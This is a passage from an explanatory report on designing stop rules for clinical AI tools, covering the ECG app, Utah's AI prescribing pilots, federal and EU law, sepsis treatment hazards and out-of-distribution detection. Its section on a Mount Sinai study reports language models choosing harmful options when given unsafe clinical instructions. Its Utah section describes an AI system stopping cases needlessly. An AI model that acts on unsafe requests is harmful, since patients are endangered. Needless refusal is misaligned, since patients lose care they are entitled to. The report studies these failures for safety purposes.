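Apple's ECG app records a 30-second electrocardiogram from a watch and checks it for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. People use it at home without a prescription, so FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for ECG App* defines this type of product as software that can provide information for identifying abnormal rhythms but is not intended to provide a diagnosis.

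According to the intended use in Innolitics' *ECG App*, the app is not for people under 22 and is not recommended for people with another known arrhythmia, and users should not act on a result without consulting a health professional. The software cannot independently check a user's age or arrhythmia history. It can compare a date of birth with the age limit, but the user supplies the date.

The app measures heart rate and checks for atrial fibrillation only within exact limits. The first version did not check below 50 or above 120 beats per minute. The second version, which the FDA cleared in October 2020, raised the upper limit to 150 and added a "high heart rate" result for people between 100 and 150 with no sign of atrial fibrillation. Recordings below 50 or above 150 are inconclusive. The app also gives a separate "poor recording" result for signals it can't read.

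A patient in atrial fibrillation at 130 beats per minute would have had an inconclusive recording in 2019 but could have a positive one today, because the software version has changed. A clinic that accepts these recordings from patients therefore needs to know which version made them. A stop rule copied from an old manual may reject results that the current software is authorised to give.

The limits also affect how to interpret the app's accuracy. In the trial of the first version, the app correctly identified 98.3% of atrial fibrillation recordings and 99.6% of normal ones, but these figures exclude the about 12% of recordings it left unclassified. Because of the upper limit, the app will not identify atrial fibrillation at 160 beats per minute, even though someone with that rhythm may need help urgently.

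Apple also warns that the app cannot detect a heart attack. No check on the recording can enforce that limit, because the danger arises when a user relies on the app to rule out a heart attack. A person with chest pain may see "sinus rhythm", meaning a normal rhythm, and decide not to call an ambulance. For such situations, the FDA's regulation relies on the labelling, which must describe when the device may not perform as expected.

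### Prescription renewals in Utah

A contract sets the stop conditions for Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals, which the company Doctronic runs. State law allows the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy to waive certain state rules for a company that accepts a safety plan. The terms appear in the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which all three parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "Draft" in its title.

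Doctronic's AI system in Utah may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if the drug is on the approved list. It may not start a drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that injectable drugs are also excluded. Warfarin and lithium, which require regular blood tests, are not on the list. But the list includes the anticoagulants apixaban and rivaroxaban, and flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug that can itself cause dangerous rhythms.

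A request goes through these steps:

1. The patient, who must live in Utah, proves their identity and photographs the bottle or an old label. If the system can't match the name or read the prescription, it ends the request.
2. The system queries Surescripts, a US network for electronic prescriptions. If there is a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, a clinician licensed in Utah takes over.
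3. The system asks whether the drug is working, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and any blood tests the drug requires.
4. A physician takes over if the case falls outside guidelines, the information conflicts, the patient may have a complication from the drug, or clinical complexity exceeds "predetermined safety thresholds".

Patients can ask for a physician at any point, and pharmacists can refer any renewal to one.

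The drug list and the Surescripts check are good stop rules because software can compare two records regardless of the AI system's conclusions about the patient. The complexity condition is much weaker because the contract gives no figures for the thresholds, and a system that misinterprets a case may also fail to classify it as complex.

The blood-test question has a different weakness because it depends on the patient's memory. Someone taking spironolactone, which is on the list and can raise potassium to a dangerous level, may not know whether their last result was normal. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) examined whether to make renewals conditional on access to the patient's existing health record. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of undated slides for the state's medical board, includes better requirements on health records and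 the removal of one drug from the list among the improvements to the pilot.

A second pilot, run by Legion, renews psychiatric prescriptions and has more specific conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce lists suicidality, severe adverse effects, signs of mania, pregnancy and a patient's request for human review as "hard stops" that send the case to a clinician immediately. The pilot also excludes benzodiazepines and antipsychotics. Excluding a drug class requires only a list, but a stop for suicidality works only if the AI detects it in the conversation, so the hospital or regulator has to test how often it does.

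Doctronic's contract also sets three phases of review. Physicians approve every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches a pharmacy, review every renewal for the next 1,000 patients after it does, and then review a sample of 5–10% each month. The pilot was still in the first phase when the state published results for the first five months in May 2026. The system had recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with it 91% of the time. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the other 28% went to a physician. Fierce Healthcare cautions that the sample was small and that Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing.

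Legion must reach more than 98% agreement with physicians in its first phase and more than 99% in its second. Doctronic's contract requires the company to measure agreement but sets no minimum, and 91% would be well below the minimum set for Legion. In its slides, the state defends the system by saying that reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other, and that the system generally erred on the side of caution. If both claims are correct, many of the disagreements were false stops, and a second physician might also miss a 98% target. An outside evaluation had begun when the state prepared the slides.

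The lack of a minimum level of agreement matters most for pausing the whole system. On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state objecting to the pilot and recommending its immediate suspension. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter. The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) argued that the pilot was already safe because a physician still reviewed every renewal, and that the state could modify or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. The contract goes further and lets the state end the pilot at any time, for any reason. But without a minimum level of agreement, no result obliges anyone to act.

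The safety record is reassuring but short. About three months after launch, the state's page on the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, reported no serious incidents, and the company had rated none of the disagreements above "minor-to-moderate" risk. Outside testers had found vulnerabilities in deliberate attacks on the system, but the state considered harm to typical users unlikely and noted that hard stops prevent the system from dispensing controlled substances without authorisation.

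The contract's first 12 months ended in October 2026, and it allows one extension of up to a year. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three more pilots that Utah had approved by that month. One of them, from Nolla Health, issues first prescriptions for acne. It is open only to adults, offers only topical treatments, and excludes severe acne. According to the company, the software can select only from pre-approved treatment pathways. This strongly enforces the intended use, since no oral drug is among the options, but it does not help if the software misjudges severe acne as mild.

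### What US federal law adds

Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asked in the ASCO AI in Oncology article whether Nolla's software is a medical device and, if so, whether the FDA had authorised it. Software that isn't legally a device has no FDA-reviewed indications, so a hospital would find fewer ready-made stop conditions for it.

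In 2016, Congress exempted some decision support software from the definition of a device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that the software must meet four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals, which excludes IDx-DR and the ECG app. It must work with medical information, and it must support health professionals, so a tool that deals directly with patients does not qualify. Finally, it must let professionals independently review the basis for a recommendation rather than rely primarily on the recommendation itself, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

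The FDA's final guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026), replaced a 2022 version and gives the agency's current interpretation of these criteria. According to Faegre Drinker's *Key Updates in FDA's 2026 General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the FDA expects developers of exempt software to provide clear, accessible documentation. A hospital would look in that documentation for limits on use.

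The exemption relies on the clinician to catch a bad recommendation, and none of its four criteria requires the software to block one. A clinician could check every reason the sepsis tool gives for suspecting an infection and still overlook the penicillin allergy. If the patient is deteriorating, the clinician may not have time to check the reasons at all.

Another federal rule covers predictive tools supplied with certified electronic health records. Since January 2025, suppliers have had to give users a description of each tool, including the tasks, situations and populations it should not be used for, and its known risks, inappropriate settings and limitations. This is close to a ready-made list of stop conditions, but the rule only requires suppliers to describe them. In December 2025, the federal health IT office proposed removing these "model card" requirements in a deregulatory package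 called HTI-5. A hospital would be wise to require the same list in its purchase contract, so that the supplier must still provide it if the certification rules change.

### What the EU AI Act will require

The European Union's AI Act covers disclosure and the power to stop an AI system. It treats medical software as high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it. Three of its articles are directly relevant to stop rules.

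Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions that state the system's intended purpose, its level of accuracy, the input data it needs, and foreseeable circumstances in which using it could endanger health. Where appropriate, the instructions must also describe how it performs for particular groups of people. A hospital could turn much of this into tests on age, diagnosis, equipment and missing data.

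Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to disregard, override or reverse its output in any particular case, and to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A tool could comply without enforcing any stop rule, because the article still permits it to let clinicians accept every recommendation.

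Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital, to follow the instructions, assign oversight to competent people, and ensure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. If the organisation has reason to consider that the system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use of the whole system and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. It does not need proof of harm before doing so.

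None of these duties applies to medical devices yet. The AI Omnibus, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 according to the National Law Review, postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, a year later than originally planned, and 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems. These stand-alone systems include software that triages emergency patients. Tools already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline.

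The duties could also shrink, because the European Commission will be able to limit how the AI Act applies where sector law already contains similar requirements, as SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* explains. Until 2028, European hospitals must rely mainly on existing device law. Under that law, a manufacturer must first reduce a risk through safe design, then add protective measures such as alarms, and finally provide warnings and training for the risk that remains.

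### Conditions that nobody enforces

Applied to the conditions above, that ranking shows how many of them depend on a person remembering to check.

| Condition | Who or what enforces it |
|---|---|
| Retinal photograph is too poor | IDx-DR gives no disease result |
| Patient is pregnant or already has retinopathy | Clinic staff |
| Heart rate is below 50 or above 150 | The ECG app gives no rhythm result |
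| User has another known arrhythmia | The user |
| Utah patient requests a controlled substance | A hard stop in the software |
| Utah patient's case is clinically complex | The AI system, which must recognise the complexity |

The software mostly enforces conditions it can measure from its own inputs. People have to check conditions about the patient's history, even when the information is already in an electronic record. A hospital can often automate these checks by connecting the software to the record.

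If a hospital doesn't enforce the limits on a device's label and a patient is harmed, someone has to decide who is responsible. Suppose the label restricts a sepsis tool to adults, but the hospital runs it on every ward and it recommends an adult dose for a nine-year-old. The developer can point to the label, and the doctor may never have seen it. The hospital chose the wards and had the child's date of birth, so it could have prevented the error most easily. Because the limit was in writing, it would also be hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen the danger.

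In 2019, the American Medical Association adopted a policy that developers of autonomous clinical AI should accept liability for failures of the system itself, and that an organisation should be liable if it mandates a tool in a way that prevents others from reducing the risk. Courts have decided few cases about clinical AI, so neither principle is a guide to how a court would rule. Utah's contract with Doctronic leaves liability to ordinary law. The state agreed not to pursue certain licensing violations by the company and its named prescribers, but an injured patient keeps every legal remedy against the company.

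A hospital that collects stop conditions and then leaves them in a file could therefore be worse off than before, since the file is evidence that the hospital knew about them. Each condition needs either a software check or a named person who checks it before anyone acts on the output. For IDx-DR, a clinic could set its ordering system to refuse a screening request until someone has recorded whether the patient is pregnant.

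## Turning clinical hazards into written stop rules

Labels and laws describe patients in general and rarely cover the harm that a specific recommendation could do to a specific patient. For example, a litre of fluid could harm someone whose lungs are already filling with fluid. A hospital has to write the rules for these dangers itself. It can start from the injury and work back to the data that would have given warning of it.

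### From a harm to a rule

The work has five steps, illustrated here with very low blood pressure:

1. Name the harm. A patient's organs fail because blood pressure stays too low for too long.
2. Find the recommendation that would cause it. The tool advises giving neither fluids nor a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure.
3. Find data that reveal the danger in time. The bedside monitor records mean arterial pressure, the average pressure over a heartbeat.
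4. Choose a threshold. The rule might apply below 55 mmHg.
5. List the exceptions. A dying patient who has chosen comfort care should not receive drugs to raise blood pressure.

*Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (ISO 14971, 2019), from the International Organization for Standardization, defines the terms that device manufacturers use for the first two steps. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous situation is one in which somebody is exposed to it. Clinicians often call the hazardous situation a hazard too. Penicillin is a hazard on every ward, but the hazardous situation arises only when an allergic patient is about to receive it. A stop rule has to describe the situation, because a rule about the hazard alone would ban the drug.

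The standard also has a clause on risks that control measures create. A stop rule is a control measure, and false stops are one of those risks.

To find the harmful recommendations, a team can apply a list of guidewords to everything the tool does. *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning*, which Britain's National Health Service last edited in 2023, lists several such techniques, including one that uses the words incorrect, early, late, commission and omission. For the invented sepsis tool, "omission" suggests recommending nothing for a patient with sepsis. "Commission" suggests recommending an antibiotic for a dying patient who wants only comfort, "incorrect" suggests an adult dose for a child, and "late" suggests advice based on this morning's blood pressure. The guidance warns that engineers and safety staff are unlikely to identify the hazards correctly alone,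 so clinicians should take part.

Some hazards never become stop rules because they don't appear in any data. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, examined the AI Clinician, a research system from Imperial College London that recommends doses of fluids and vasopressors for intensive care patients with sepsis. Patients lose some fluid in ways that no electronic record captures. The system could therefore recommend more fluid for a patient when any doctor at the bedside can see that the patient already has too much, and a rule based only on the record can't detect the error.

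Habli and colleagues also describe how the AI Clinician could recommend a sudden change in vasopressor dose, because it makes a new recommendation every four hours without using the patient's earlier states. Software could easily detect this hazard by comparing the recommended dose with the current one, and could reject any jump above a set size.

### Choosing the threshold

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a six-stage method from the University of York for showing, with evidence, that a machine-learning component is safe enough for its job. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, illustrate it with a self-driving car that must halt at stop signs. They first ask how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver. They then work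 out how far away the car must detect a sign to brake comfortably. They arrive at a testable requirement that the software must detect a stop sign in 95% of video frames when the sign is within 80 metres.

A car that brakes for a nonexistent sign may cause a rear-end collision, so Paterson and colleagues also limit false detections to fewer than 1% of frames. Clinical thresholds must also balance missed stops against false stops. According to Habli and colleagues, doctors have traditionally aimed for a mean arterial pressure above 65 mmHg in sepsis. A rule set at 65 would give early warning but would probably also reject sound advice for many patients whose pressure is slightly low. Lowering the threshold to 55 would cause fewer false stops but leave staff less time to act.

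AMLAS covers the whole development of a model, so most of it is the manufacturer's work. A hospital that buys a finished tool can still use the first two stages, which turn a hazard into a testable requirement.

### Four hazards in sepsis treatment

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) applied AMLAS to the AI Clinician in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. Doctors don't agree on exact safe limits for sepsis treatment, so the team used expert opinion and published research to define four hazardous scenarios, covering too little and too much of each treatment. They then counted how often clinicians had made each hazardous choice across the 984,269 usable decision points in MIMIC-III, a database of past intensive care patients.

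| Hazardous choice | Patient's condition | Decision points with this condition | Share where clinicians made the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | Mean arterial pressure below 55 | 29,089 | 53.7% |
| Highest vasopressor dose (above 0.65 µg/kg/min) | Mean arterial pressure above 95 | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| No fluid | Mean arterial pressure 55 or below, central venous pressure 5 or below | 661 | 53.8% |
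| Highest fluid dose (above 240 mL an hour) | Mean arterial pressure 75 or above, central venous pressure 15 or above, more than 10 litres of fluid accumulated | 9,409 | 37.4% |

All pressures are in mmHg. Central venous pressure, measured in a large vein near the heart, is a rough guide to how much fluid is in the circulation. Festor and colleagues call it a poor proxy, but the database contained no better one.

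The AI Clinician made three of the hazardous choices significantly less often than clinicians did. The difference was not statistically significant for the third row of the table, withholding fluid when both pressures were low. There is no agreed cut-off for high or low blood pressure, so the team repeated the comparison over a range of thresholds and found the same pattern. A hospital can test its own rules this way. If a small change in a threshold reverses the result, the hospital needs a reason beyond convenience for choosing that threshold.

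### A penalty discourages and a rule blocks

The team then tried to train the model to avoid the hazards. The AI Clinician uses reinforcement learning, so it learns from past cases which actions lead to the highest total reward. The original reward was positive if the patient was alive 90 days after admission to intensive care and negative if they had died. Festor and colleagues subtracted 30 points for every decision in the training data that matched one of the four scenarios, then retrained the model.

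Clinicians made a hazardous choice at 21,489 decision points, the original AI Clinician at 20,079, and the retrained version at 18,929. The penalty removed 1,150 hazardous choices, about 6% of the original model's total.

A short calculation shows how a model can keep making a choice that costs it points. Let Q(a) be the total reward the model expects from action a, before any penalty. If h is the hazardous action and s is the best safe one, the model still chooses h whenever

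Q(h) − 30 > Q(s).

Suppose the model predicts 70 points from withholding treatment and 30 from giving it, perhaps because the untreated patients in the records were less ill. The penalty reduces the 70 to 40, which is still higher than 30. A larger penalty would prevent more of these choices, but the recommendation for any one patient would still depend on the model's learned predictions.

A stop rule doesn't depend on those expectations. Software that compared each recommendation with the four scenarios would have rejected all 18,929 that still matched one, reducing coverage by 1.9 percentage points. The hospital could also write such a rule without access to the model, whereas only the developer can change the reward.

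Using both makes sense because a model that makes fewer hazardous recommendations triggers fewer stops. Festor and colleagues found that the penalty reduced the model's performance only slightly by their own measure. The estimated value of its decisions fell from 99.5 to 90, compared with 0 for the clinicians' decisions. Some fall was inevitable because the new score includes the penalties. But the estimates come from old records, and nobody treated a patient on the retrained model's advice.

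Blocking a recommendation is also not enough when the hazard is a failure to act. If the tool advises no treatment for a patient with a pressure of 50, hiding that advice leaves the patient untreated, so the stop has to alert someone as well.

### When clinicians often break the rule

In the low-pressure scenario, clinicians made the "unsafe" choice more than half the time. A hospital that adopted that scenario as a stop rule would reject over half of its own doctors' decisions for these patients. That would mean either the rule or many of those decisions were wrong.

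Festor and colleagues compared patients who received the "unsafe" choice with those who didn't. The untreated patients tended to have less organ failure and lower lactate, and were less likely to be sedated. The team suggests that doctors may have accepted low blood pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well. Some dying patients also remained in the data despite efforts to exclude them. A stop could be wrong for both the fairly well patients and the dying ones. Habli and colleagues add that a single blood pressure target for everyone with sepsis increasingly looks inappropriate.

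The excess-fluid scenario suggests, by contrast, that a rule doctors often break may be correcting a bad habit. Clinicians gave the highest dose of fluid in 37.4% of cases where the patient probably already had too much, and did so more often when the patient was producing little urine. Festor and colleagues describe this as a common decision that may be harmful and may fail to improve blood flow to the kidneys.

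The study did not measure what happened to patients after the safe and unsafe decisions, so it can't show which explanation is right. A hospital could ask two experienced doctors to read, say, 50 of the cases that broke its draft rule. If most of the decisions were deliberate and sensible, the rule needs another condition. It might apply only when low blood pressure persists for two readings and lactate is also raised. If most were oversights, the draft is probably sound.

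The same reading would help with a rule that clinicians seldom break. They gave the highest vasopressor dose to patients with high blood pressure only 2.5% of the time, which suggests most doctors agree this is usually wrong. Festor and colleagues think some very ill patients stayed on high doses by mistake after their pressure had recovered. But some of the 2,986 decisions were probably deliberate.

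### Why exceptions must be in the rule

After a traumatic brain injury, a patient may need a higher blood pressure than usual. After a subarachnoid haemorrhage, which is bleeding around the brain, arteries can go into spasm, and doctors may use vasopressors to deliberately raise blood pressure above normal. A rule that rejects high vasopressor doses when blood pressure is above 95 mmHg would classify this treatment as a hazard. If the rule also blocked orders, it could interrupt the treatment.

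Every doctor in a neurological intensive care unit knows about this exception, but the software will apply only what somebody has written into it. An exception for "any brain injury" would be too broad, because it would exempt a patient who had a concussion ten years ago. A better exception would require a current order, signed by a doctor, that sets a blood pressure target above 95. The software can then compare the patient's pressure with that target instead of inferring the doctor's intention from a list of diagnoses.

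Festor and colleagues name other hazards they did not include, such as giving a rapid dose of fluid to a patient with heart failure or fluid in the lungs. The rule for each hazard would need its own exceptions.

### A template for a rule

A written rule needs enough detail that two programmers working separately would produce software that stops the same cases. Nine fields cover most of what they need:

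- **Condition:** the exact test, including units.
- **Data source:** the part of the record that the software reads.
- **Time window:** how old the data may be, and which timestamp counts.
- **Missing data:** what happens when the software can't complete the test.
- **Action:** what the software withholds or blocks, and whom it alerts.
- **Exceptions:** the patients to whom the rule does not apply.
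- **Override:** who, if anyone, may authorise a blocked order.
- **Owner:** the person responsible for keeping the rule correct.
- **Review date:** when the owner must next check it.

An override lets a named person approve an order that a clinician has placed on their own judgement. It never restores the AI's recommendation.

The five rules below are for the invented sepsis tool, which needs a lactate result to calculate its score. The thresholds and dates are illustrations, and a real hospital would have to justify its own. Three of the rules check whether the tool can produce a meaningful output for the patient.

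| | Age | Missing or stale lactate | Implausible units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | Patient is under 18 | No lactate result from a sample drawn in the last 6 hours | Lactate unit is not mmol/L, or value is outside 0.2–30 |
| Data source | Date of birth in the registration system | Laboratory system | Unit and value sent by the laboratory |
| Time window | Age when the tool runs | 6 hours from when staff drew the blood | Every result the model uses |
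| Missing data | Stop | Stop | Stop |
| Action | Withhold score and recommendation | Withhold both and ask the nurse whether the patient needs a new test | Withhold both and alert the laboratory |
| Exceptions | None | None | Results labelled mg/dL, after a tested conversion |
| Override | Nobody | Nobody; a new result lifts the stop | Nobody; the laboratory corrects the result |
| Owner | Clinical safety officer | Lead doctor for sepsis | Laboratory IT manager |
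| Review date | 1 June 2027, or when the label changes | 1 March 2027 | 1 June 2027, or when the laboratory changes equipment |

Emergency departments may register an unidentified patient with a placeholder date of birth, such as 1 January 1900. The age rule would accept that patient as a 126-year-old adult, so the software must treat known placeholders as missing data.

The lactate rule measures a sample's age from when staff drew the blood because results can arrive late. At noon, a sample drawn at 02:00 and reported at 07:00 is ten hours old, but would look five hours old if the software used the reporting time. The units rule needs both parts of its condition because the lactate of 18 mg/dL that caused the simple sepsis model's error earlier would pass a check on the number alone.

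The other two rules concern whether the treatment suits the patient.

| | Recorded anaphylaxis to the drug | Comfort care only |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Past anaphylaxis to the recommended drug, or to a related drug on the pharmacy's list | Active order for comfort care only |
| Data source | Allergy list | Orders that limit treatment |
| Time window | A reaction at any time in the past | Orders active when the tool runs |
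| Missing data | Stop until someone has asked about allergies | No order counts as "no"; stop if the software can't read the orders |
| Action | Withhold the drug recommendation, block orders for the drug and alert a pharmacist, but still show the sepsis score | Withhold score and recommendation |
| Exceptions | An allergy specialist has tested the patient and ruled out the allergy | None |
| Override | An allergy specialist and a pharmacist together, for the order only | Nobody; the senior doctor can change the care order |
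| Owner | Chief pharmacist | Lead doctor for palliative care |
| Review date | 1 March 2027 | 1 June 2027 |

The anaphylaxis rule leaves the sepsis score on the screen because the patient may urgently need a different antibiotic. The comfort care rule must not treat every limit on treatment as comfort care. A patient who has declined resuscitation may still want antibiotics, and a rule that classed this patient as comfort care would hide the tool's advice from their doctors.

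### "Unknown" is not "no"

Both tables have a row for missing data because software can easily mishandle it. A programmer might write the allergy rule as "stop if the list contains anaphylaxis to penicillin". If nobody has asked the patient about allergies, the list is empty and the recommendation goes through, just as it would for a patient who has no allergies.

Suppose the tool recommends a penicillin for 1,000 patients, and 100 of them have an empty allergy list. One of the 100 has had an anaphylactic reaction. If the software treats an empty list as "no allergies", it will pass a recommendation that could kill that patient. Treating the list as "unknown" and stopping would catch the error but also produce 99 false stops. Staff can clear many of those by asking the patient and recording a dated entry of "no known allergies".

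Each test in a stop rule needs three possible answers: "yes", "no" and "unknown". The software should stop the output if the answer to a condition is "yes" or "unknown", but only a "yes" to an exception should lift the stop. For example, if nobody has recorded a high blood pressure target for a patient with a brain injury, the software should not assume that one exists.

An empty field sometimes means "no". Most patients have no comfort care order, and if the software treated each missing order as unknown, it would stop almost every recommendation. Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026) address this in *Hybrid AI Patterns*, a catalogue of ways to combine language models with executable rules. In their rule language, a program can treat missing facts as unknown except in categories the programmer has declared complete. A hospital could reasonably declare its comfort care orders complete, because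 a doctor must write an order before that care begins. It couldn't do the same for allergies, because a patient can have an allergy that nobody has recorded.

Handschuh and colleagues also distinguish kinds of failure. For the lactate rule, the laboratory system may not respond, it may send a message the software can't read, the result may carry an ambiguous comment, or nobody may have taken a sample. The software should stop in all four cases, but the first two need a technician, the ambiguous comment needs a call to the laboratory, and the missing sample needs a nurse. If the screen shows only "data unavailable", staff won't know which problem they have.

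One pattern in the catalogue combines verdicts from several sources by taking the strictest and treating a missing verdict as a reason for caution. In the sepsis tool, if four rules pass and the fifth crashes, the software withholds the output.

### Rules in code and instructions in prompts

If the tool uses a language model, a hospital could write its stop rules into the prompt, the text that gives the model its instructions. This is quick and needs no programmer, but the rules work only when the model follows them.

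In *Aletheia*, Walusimbi, Oguti and colleagues (2026) chose code for this reason. Aletheia is a diagnostic assistant for clinics in sub-Saharan Africa that runs a small language model offline on a laptop. They did not want it to give drug doses, but they expected that the model, if asked for a 3 kg newborn's dose of gentamicin, an antibiotic, would usually answer even when the prompt told it not to. They consider a wrong dose in that case the most harmful output the system could produce.

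A separate program therefore screens the clinician's text before the model starts. It refuses five kinds of request: doses for children or by body weight, doses of controlled or sedative drugs, other drug doses, prescriptions, and lethal doses. It refuses only when the text contains both a sign of a request and a sign of the hazard. If it checked only for the hazard, it would reject an ordinary case history for mentioning that the patient had already received 500 mg of an antibiotic. The screen also runs before the system looks up saved answers from earlier cases, so a saved answer can't bypass it.

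On 21 test questions, the screen refused 9 and passed 12, with no errors. This is a very small test, and a screen that missed one hazardous request in five would still catch all nine about 13% of the time. The screen also depends on wording, so an unusual abbreviation or a misspelt drug name might get past it. The sepsis tool's allergy rule avoids that problem if it compares coded entries in the record, but it still fails if someone typed the allergy into a free-text note.

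Walusimbi and colleagues argue that a refusal written in code gives the same result every time, that others can test and audit it, and that it stays the same when developers retrain or replace the model. A hospital would value the last point most, because suppliers may update their models often. Aletheia's confidence would have been a poor substitute for a coded refusal, because its stated probabilities differed from its observed accuracy by an average of 27.5 percentage points, with the widest gap for critical illnesses.

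A larger study, the preprint *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2026), measured how far instructions in a prompt can help. The team, led from the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, gave 20 language models multiple-choice cases in which someone asks for something unsafe, such as ignoring an allergy alert. In one case, a patient's discharge plan called for blood tests within a week, and someone asked to skip them to reduce workload. Some prompts added pressure, such as an order from a superior or a warning about the consequences of refusing. Some included a short reminder to "verify or escalate rather than proceed" if a choice conflicted with policy or patient safety. Nordqvist (2026), in *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study*, reports that *Communications Medicine* published the study on 26 September 2026.

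The researchers collected more than 10 million answers to 601 cases.

| Share of answers that were potentially harmful | Without reminder | With reminder |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 16.6% | 10.1% |
| Invented cases | 10.6% | 7.2% |
| Cases based on real discharge records | 46.6% | 24.5% |

The reminder helped 19 of the 20 models, according to Nordqvist, and it takes almost no effort to add. But even with the reminder, the models still chose a harmful option in nearly a quarter of the cases based on real records. Pressure explains little of this, because without the reminder they chose a harmful option in 44.4% of those cases when the request was neutral and in only 48.6% under the most effective kind of pressure.

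The models were also inconsistent. Nordqvist reports that when the researchers ran the same prompt ten times, the model gave the same type of answer every time in 80.4% of the sets. In some of the others, it switched between safe and potentially harmful choices. A hospital that tested a prompt once and got a safe answer could therefore get a harmful one the next day.

These percentages don't estimate how often a deployed system would cause harm, because the researchers designed the cases to contain unsafe requests and the models had to pick from four options. No clinicians answered the same questions for comparison. The results show that a reminder makes unsafe answers less common but doesn't eliminate them, much like the penalty in the AI Clinician's training.

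For the sepsis tool, the age, lactate, units and comfort care rules can run before the model does, so a stopped case never reaches the model. The anaphylaxis rule has to run after the model, because it checks the drug the model recommends, but before the recommendation appears on the screen or enters the prescribing system.

A mistake in a coded rule affects every patient the rule applies to. If the pharmacy's list of penicillins leaves out one brand, the rule will miss that brand every time. Code also can't check for something the record doesn't contain. Several of the unsafe requests in the Mount Sinai study, such as proceeding without a patient's consent, may leave nothing in the record for a rule to check. A reminder in the prompt is worth having for those requests, provided that nobody counts it as a stop rule.

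## Detecting patients unlike those the model learned from

The sepsis tool's five rules all cover dangers that somebody foresaw, but nobody in 2018 could have written a rule for COVID-19. An out-of-distribution detector can cover some conditions that nobody listed. It scores how unusual a patient's data are compared with the data the model learned from, and the software rejects the model's output if the score is above a limit.

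Developers usually set the limit by scoring a sample of ordinary patients and choosing a percentile. If they choose the 99th, 1% of ordinary patients will score above the limit and trigger a false stop, even when the patient population has not changed.

### Checking one value at a time

The simplest detector is a range check, which compares one input with the lowest and highest values in the training data and flags the variable if it is out of range. For the simple lactate model described earlier, a check that rejects any lactate above 10 mmol/L would stop the overconfident outputs and show staff which result to look at.

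Range checks can flag many ordinary patients when a model has many inputs. Suppose a model uses 52 variables and each range covers 99% of patients. If the variables were independent, 41% of ordinary patients would have at least one value out of range. Real measurements are related, so the share would be lower, but a hospital might still have to widen the ranges until they caught very little. Range checks also can't detect an unusual combination of values that are each within range.

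### Distance from the average patient

Haemoglobin and haematocrit both reflect the amount of red cells in the blood, so a patient with a high value for one usually has a high value for both. To compare them, software can standardise each result by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of spread. A standardised value of 2 is two standard deviations above average.

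The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a patient is from the average, allowing for the way the variables move together. If the two tests have a correlation of 0.9, the squared distance for standardised values a and b is

d² = (a² − 2 × 0.9 × ab + b²) / (1 − 0.9²).

For a patient with the values (2, 2), this gives (4 − 7.2 + 4) / 0.19, or 4.2. For a patient with (2, −2), the result is (4 + 7.2 + 4) / 0.19, or 80. If both tests follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, 99% of patients have a squared distance below 9.2. With 9.2 as the limit, the first patient passes and the second is far over.

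Each of the second patient's values is ordinary by itself, since about one patient in 22 is at least two standard deviations from average on any one test. But the combination is almost impossible, and the most likely explanation is an error, such as two people's results in one record.

With more variables, the formula becomes

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ),

where x is the list of the patient's values, μ is the list of averages, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each variable varies and how closely each pair moves together. The calculation requires the inverse of Σ, which doesn't exist when there are more variables than patients. Lu and Ishwaran (2026), in *General OOD detection via model-aware and subspace-aware variable priority*, had to leave this method out of their tests on five sets of cancer gene data for that reason. One set had 713 gene measurements from only 86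 patients.

The method also treats the training patients as a single cloud around one average. If half had heart surgery and half had pneumonia, the average could fall between the two groups, where there are hardly any patients. An unusual patient in that gap would get a low score.

### Rebuilding the record

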